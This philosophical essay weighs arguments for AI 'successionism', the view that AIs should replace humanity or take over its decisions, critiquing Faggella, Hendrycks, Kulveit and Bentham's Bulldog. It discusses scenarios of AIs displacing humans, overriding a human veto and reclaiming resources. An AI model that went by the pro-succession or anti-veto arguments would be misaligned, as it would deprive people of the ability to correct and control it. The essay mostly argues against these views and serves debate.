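Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor". By his definition, quoted in Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, a worthy successor would have more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, "and (subsequently)" more moral value. In a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he describes it as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it decide the future of life.

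The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three qualities, which is doubtful. Some bacteria can survive boiling, drought and radiation, but nobody thinks this gives them moral value. Faggella's argument about consciousness is better. He told a symposium in New York that the capacity for experience may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is only a torch carrying the flame. If AI could carry the flame much further, and enjoy kinds of bliss we can't imagine, he thinks we should consider letting it.

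He also expects humanity to fade out fairly soon after machines reach general intelligence. He doubts that we will have much control over this, though we might arrange "a nice way of bowing out". If he is right, it makes sense to care what comes after us, but caring about our successors doesn't mean recommending that we die out.

Sigal Samuel covered the New York symposium for Vox in September 2025, agreeing to name only the keynote speakers. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. A biologist told her that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a large AI company said he would be content if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live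 on in them.

Samuel concludes that successionism is becoming highly influential. But we can't infer from the guest list how many people believe in it, because Faggella chose whom to invite and some guests came to disagree. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

The label "AI successionism" can also hide how much the idea's critics and supporters have in common. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Even Musk may have moved towards Page's position. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small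 program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us, although people could start up something greater and still be alive afterwards.

### What the comparison with racism supports

The charge of prejudice is partly convincing. If a machine could feel a burn exactly as you do, it would be hard to explain why its pain should matter less because it was made of silicon. Dismissing that pain because "it's only a machine" would be the same kind of mistake as dismissing a person's pain because of their skin colour.

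But the principle behind this, that equal interests deserve equal weight, doesn't imply that humans should be replaced. People who fought racism didn't conclude that one race ought to die out and leave its land to another. If humans and digital minds count equally, the natural conclusion is that they should share the future. To argue that we should give way, Page would also need to claim that digital minds count for more than we do or would get more out of the future.

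Sutton seems to supply a premise of this kind when he asks why AIs shouldn't be more powerful than people if they become smarter. His suggestion is uncomfortably close to what defenders of empire said about the peoples they ruled. Sutton could answer that the imperialists were wrong about who was smarter, whereas superintelligent machines really would be smarter than us. Thomas Jefferson, though he didn't live by the principle, gave a good reply to that in 1809 when he wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding hadn't made him the master of other people or their property.

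Someone can also prefer a human future without thinking that human pain matters more. A woman who hopes for grandchildren doesn't usually believe they will count for more than other people's. So the charge of prejudice applies to some reasons for wanting humans to continue but not to others.

### Williams and the benevolent aliens

In his 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams accepted the word "prejudice" with some irony. He thought the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important, so we can't be exaggerating our importance to it. In his view, human beings matter to one another, and we do our moral thinking from a human point of view. Samuel similarly says in Vox that value is always value to someone.

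This is a good answer to anyone who says that cosmic evolution requires us to step aside. It is less effective against Faggella's hope for blissful machines, because those machines would also be someone, with lives that are valuable to them. He can appeal to their point of view instead of the universe's. We would then have to decide whether the happiness of beings who don't exist yet gives us a reason to create them, which philosophers disagree about even outside debates over AI.

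Williams also argued that "he's a human being" is a different kind of reason from "he's white". Racists have rarely given skin colour as their whole reason, and have usually added false claims about intelligence or character. Somebody who pulls a stranger out of a river needs no reason beyond the fact that a person was drowning.

Williams is right about how people talk, but a racist could admit that the people he despises are as clever and decent as he is, and say that he favours white people simply because he is white. His honesty wouldn't make his attitude any better. If favouring humans is more acceptable than that, it must be for some other reason.

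In Williams's best-known example, benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive on Earth, study us carefully and conclude that it would be better to remove us. Williams thinks that if a human sided with them because their reasoning was impartial, it would be appropriate to ask, "Which side are you on?"

White opponents of apartheid must have heard similar questions from their neighbours, and they were right to side with the people the neighbours feared. But apartheid's opponents were asking white South Africans to give up a privilege, while the aliens want us to give up our lives. We can resist the aliens for the same reason anybody may resist being killed, without believing that our species has special rights. So the example supports self-defence better than it supports a general preference for humans.

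Williams was mostly thinking about animals, who can't take part in arguments about how we should treat them, whereas a conscious machine could. This difference also matters, because if the machine asked why it should go without something so that we could have more, answering "because we're human" would give it no reason to agree.

### Agar on what our species values

In *Humanity's End*, Agar gives a different defence, which he calls species-relativism. He argues that members of one species can rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Finishing a marathon, for example, means a great deal to creatures who get tired. A being that could cross a continent in an hour might see no point in it, and neither would be mistaken. Humans can therefore have good reason to turn down radical enhancement even if enhanced lives are excellent for those who live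 them.

Persson accused Agar of bias towards mere persons, but a species-relativist isn't claiming that human lives are better. Her reasoning is more like that of a musician who refuses a well-paid job in a bank. The musician can admit that bankers live well and still be right that she would lose what matters most to her.

The weakness of the argument is that values don't divide neatly between humans and machines. Plenty of people have no interest in marathons or children, and the biologist at Faggella's symposium was eager to become something else. Machines that had learned from human culture might value friendship or music more than some humans do. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. He also considers whether they would be conscious and care about art, science and philosophy.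 Someone who uses tests like these prefers a future with certain qualities, and would have to welcome machines that passed.

Posthumans could also apply Agar's argument to their own experiences. It gives both groups a reason to keep their own way of life, but it can't settle whether humans or posthumans should get the last habitable land.

### Preferring our own

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery favors humanity in the same way that she favors her family. She prefers her family to strangers with similar traits, and doesn't expect the strangers to agree. Her preference for humanity doesn't rely on humans having any special qualities, and she concedes that it would be hard to justify from an impartial point of view. She thinks most people share her wish that our species go on existing.

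She says that biology gave her this preference, but biology also gave us an urge to hurt people who stand in our way, so a biological origin can't make a preference acceptable. We try to control that urge, but we are glad to love our families. We have to judge the preference for humans the same way, by whether we still endorse it after thinking about what it leads to. Most people probably would endorse it if it only leads them to want descendants.

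In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier thing and was caused by it, and DNA is only one way of producing the resemblance. Since AIs inherit our culture, Hanson concludes that anyone who wants to favour their own descendants should favour AIs.

This definition also makes a novel its author's descendant, and Hanson admits that it covers pebbles that you kick into other pebbles. It is too broad for us to use in deciding whom to love. One of Hanson's criteria for which descendants most deserve our indulgence is that they do the least harm to our other descendants. AIs that displaced our grandchildren would do badly on that criterion.

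Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, goes further than Panickssery and argues that partiality isn't a bias at all. He thinks of a person's identity as a pattern of memories, values and relationships, parts of which exist in other people. A parent who rescues their own child from a fire instead of two strangers is responding correctly to how much of the parent's pattern the child carries. To evaluate an outcome, you multiply each being's well-being, *w*, by its connectedness to you, *c*, and add up the results:

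*S* = Σ *c* × *w*

An egoist gives his own interests a weight *c* of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone's interests a weight of 1. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie in between. He thinks communities have patterns too, so a mayor of Chicago who sold the city's parks to build an ecstatically happy computer would betray the people whose trustee she was.

Hendrycks believes this rules out replacing humanity with trillions of barely contented AIs. The AIs would share little of our history. His preferred way of measuring *c* also divides the credit for each piece of the pattern among all the beings that carry it, so a trillion copies of the same piece get no more credit than one.

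However, dividing the credit also means that each piece contributes according to the *average* well-being of its carriers, which very happy AIs would raise even though barely contented ones would lower it. Suppose that humans have 50 points of well-being each and carry the whole pattern between them, so *S* is 50. If AIs with 100 points each replaced them and carried a fraction *f* of the pattern, *S* would be 100 × *f*, which is more than 50 whenever *f* is above one half. So by this formula, it would be better to replace us with beings who were twice as happy and had absorbed most of what we are. Hendrycks could say that AIs would absorb much less than half, because so much of a community consists of private memories and relationships. That may be true now, but how much AIs absorb depends on how we build them.

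### How far loyalty can go

If loyalty to humans is like loyalty to a family or a country, it should have similar limits. Those loyalties give us some freedom to favor our own with what is ours, but very little freedom to harm others. A father may spend his wages on his daughter's school trip while other children stay at home, but he may not steal another child's money to pay for it. Citizens may spend most of their taxes on one another, but they may not enslave foreigners.

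On these terms, people may decline to build their successors, refuse to hand over the Earth to them, and defend themselves if machines attack. But if conscious machines already existed, loyalty to humans wouldn't justify torturing them for entertainment or deleting them to make room for more films. The answer would be less clear if they needed electricity that we wanted for air conditioning. A country can't fairly let its residents starve because they weren't born there, and whoever creates a being with needs usually takes on a duty to meet them.

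Race is a poor basis for this kind of loyalty. People of the same race needn't know one another, share institutions or depend on one another, and racial loyalty has mostly served to deny things to people of other races. Humanity as a whole doesn't share many institutions either, but we share a helpless infancy, illness and the need for company, so a Peruvian farmer and a Danish dentist can understand a good deal about each other's lives. That connection is real, though weaker than the one most people have with their friends.

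The strongest reason for treating the species differently is how much would end with it. When the Allies abolished Prussia in 1947, that didn't kill the people who lived there, and they had children who called themselves German or Polish. If humanity ended, no humans would be left to take on another identity. This gives us a stronger reason to preserve humanity than anyone had to preserve Prussia, but it doesn't permit us to treat other minds worse while doing so.

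### Who could agree to it?

Even people who would be happy to see machines inherit the Earth may doubt that they have the right to arrange it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raises this objection in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery. He also argues that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all future humans and against the wishes of our ancestors.

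The appeal to ancestors is weak. Many of ours would have been horrified that we abandoned their religion or let women vote, and we don't think we wronged them. Future humans are a harder case. We can't ask them, and if we choose extinction they will never exist. But we can't ask future people about anything else either, and we still write constitutions and build cities they will have to live with.

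Those decisions differ from extinction because later generations can reverse them. If we keep humanity going, our descendants can still decide to stop, but if we stop, nobody can decide to start again. That is a good reason to demand much more than a majority vote. Suppose that every generation held a referendum on replacing humanity and that there was only a 5% chance of a yes each time. Over a hundred generations, the chance of at least one yes would be

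1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%,

and one would be enough. A rule that let any single generation decide would make extinction almost certain, even if nearly every generation was against it.

Unanimity would be a fairer rule for the living, but it could not be achieved. If one person in a thousand refused, that would be 8 million people. Each of them could consent to having no children, but nobody else could give up a human future for them. This objection holds even if the successors would be better than us. It also applies to companies that knowingly risk human extinction for other reasons, since the public hasn't agreed to that either.

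Successionists could ask in reply who gave humans the authority to rule forever. If digital minds come to exist in large numbers, they will have a fair complaint about laws they had no part in making. But this is an argument for giving them a say, which doesn't require humans to disappear.

Kulveit thinks that a wiser humanity might some day choose to hand the future over to something else, but that we are nowhere near the limits of how wise we could become. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related suggestion on Faggella's podcast, in an episode titled *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization Is the “Successor”*. On this view, it would be premature to make that choice now, even if it might one day be right.

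### Why people might come to believe it

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionism spreads. He sets aside whether it is true, although he believes it is false and dangerous. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could kill everybody, which is uncomfortable because they also want to think of themselves as good. He expects ideas that relieve this discomfort to spread. Successionism is one such idea, because if replacing humanity is a noble step in cosmic evolution, someone who speeds it up is a hero.

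He thinks believers put the view together from ideas that were already popular. Contempt for human beings makes our loss seem smaller, the history of civil rights makes resistance look like bigotry, and talk of inevitability suggests that opposition is pointless. He adds that chatbots that persuade users they are conscious may help spread the idea.

This is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to show that discomfort leads people to successionism. Even if he is right, people can believe true things for comforting reasons. A widow may believe in heaven because she misses her husband, but her grief is not evidence about whether heaven exists. One reader commented that somebody could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs before answering their arguments.

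Explaining why successionists hold their view is useful mainly when their opinions are offered as evidence. If AI developers would find succession attractive whether or not it was a good idea, the fact that some of them do is only weak evidence for it. Our own dislike of the idea is also weak evidence against it, because most of us would hate to be replaced even if it were for the best.

### Handing over decisions

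Humans could survive without staying in charge. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that they should be willing to change their values in response to good moral arguments. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the piece as a guest post.

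Bentham's Bulldog thinks such AIs could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and could act quickly enough to keep up with fast technological change. Nearly every past society committed terrible wrongs that it barely noticed, so ours probably does too. We pay almost no attention to the suffering of wild animals, and we might ignore the suffering of digital minds on a far larger scale. Better advice might not help, since many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it.

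The post sets several conditions for handing over to AIs. We should have strong evidence that they aren't secretly pursuing other aims. They should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and avoid making their current values permanent. They should also have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and there should first be a period when humans make the big decisions in consultation with them.

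Unlike Shiller's plan, this arrangement doesn't require human extinction. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe, which most people have no plans for. A person could support this and still want humanity to last forever, or could agree with Shiller that happier beings should replace us without thinking that a machine should govern anybody.

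But the two proposals are closer than this makes them sound. In a footnote, Bentham's Bulldog favours Faggella's "worthy successor" over an "eternal hominid kingdom". And AIs that are free to follow moral arguments might be persuaded by Shiller's. They would then have a reason to take back the solar system, unless they also believed in keeping promises even to people who use resources inefficiently.

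Much depends on how bad human government would be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without guidance from any moral theory would have less than 10% of the value of one based on a reasonable compromise between theories, which would itself have less than 10% of the value of the best future. If the first figure is as high as 10% and failure would be worth nothing, trying for the compromise would be a good bet whenever its chance of success was above one in ten. But these are only guesses, and failure could be much worse than nothing if the AIs had terrible values.

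The post compares a human veto over superintelligent AIs to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The comparison is weakened by the lack of an agreed way to measure who is better at ethics. A beginner can learn that Carlsen is better by losing to him. If an AI recommends something that seems monstrous to us, we have no similar way to tell whether it understands ethics better than we do or has made a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers to test AIs' philosophical ability, but they disagree about most of the questions we would want the AIs to answer.

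The post also recommends making an early handover reversible, with a legal process through which humans could take back control. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the chess comparison. We would most want to take back control when the AIs were doing something we thought was wrong and they thought was right. The handover is reversible only if we can stop them then, which means keeping the beginner's veto.

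Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters already hand over decisions to representatives and that children don't vote at all. But voters can remove their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo objects in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that even optimistic visions of life under superintelligence leave little room for people to determine their own future. A woman whose parents chose her career and husband could reasonably resent it, even if she were happier than if she had chosen for herself. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the benefits to billions of digital minds would outweigh the loss of one person's vote. That would be a strong reason if those minds already existed and needed our help, but we can still decide whether to create them.
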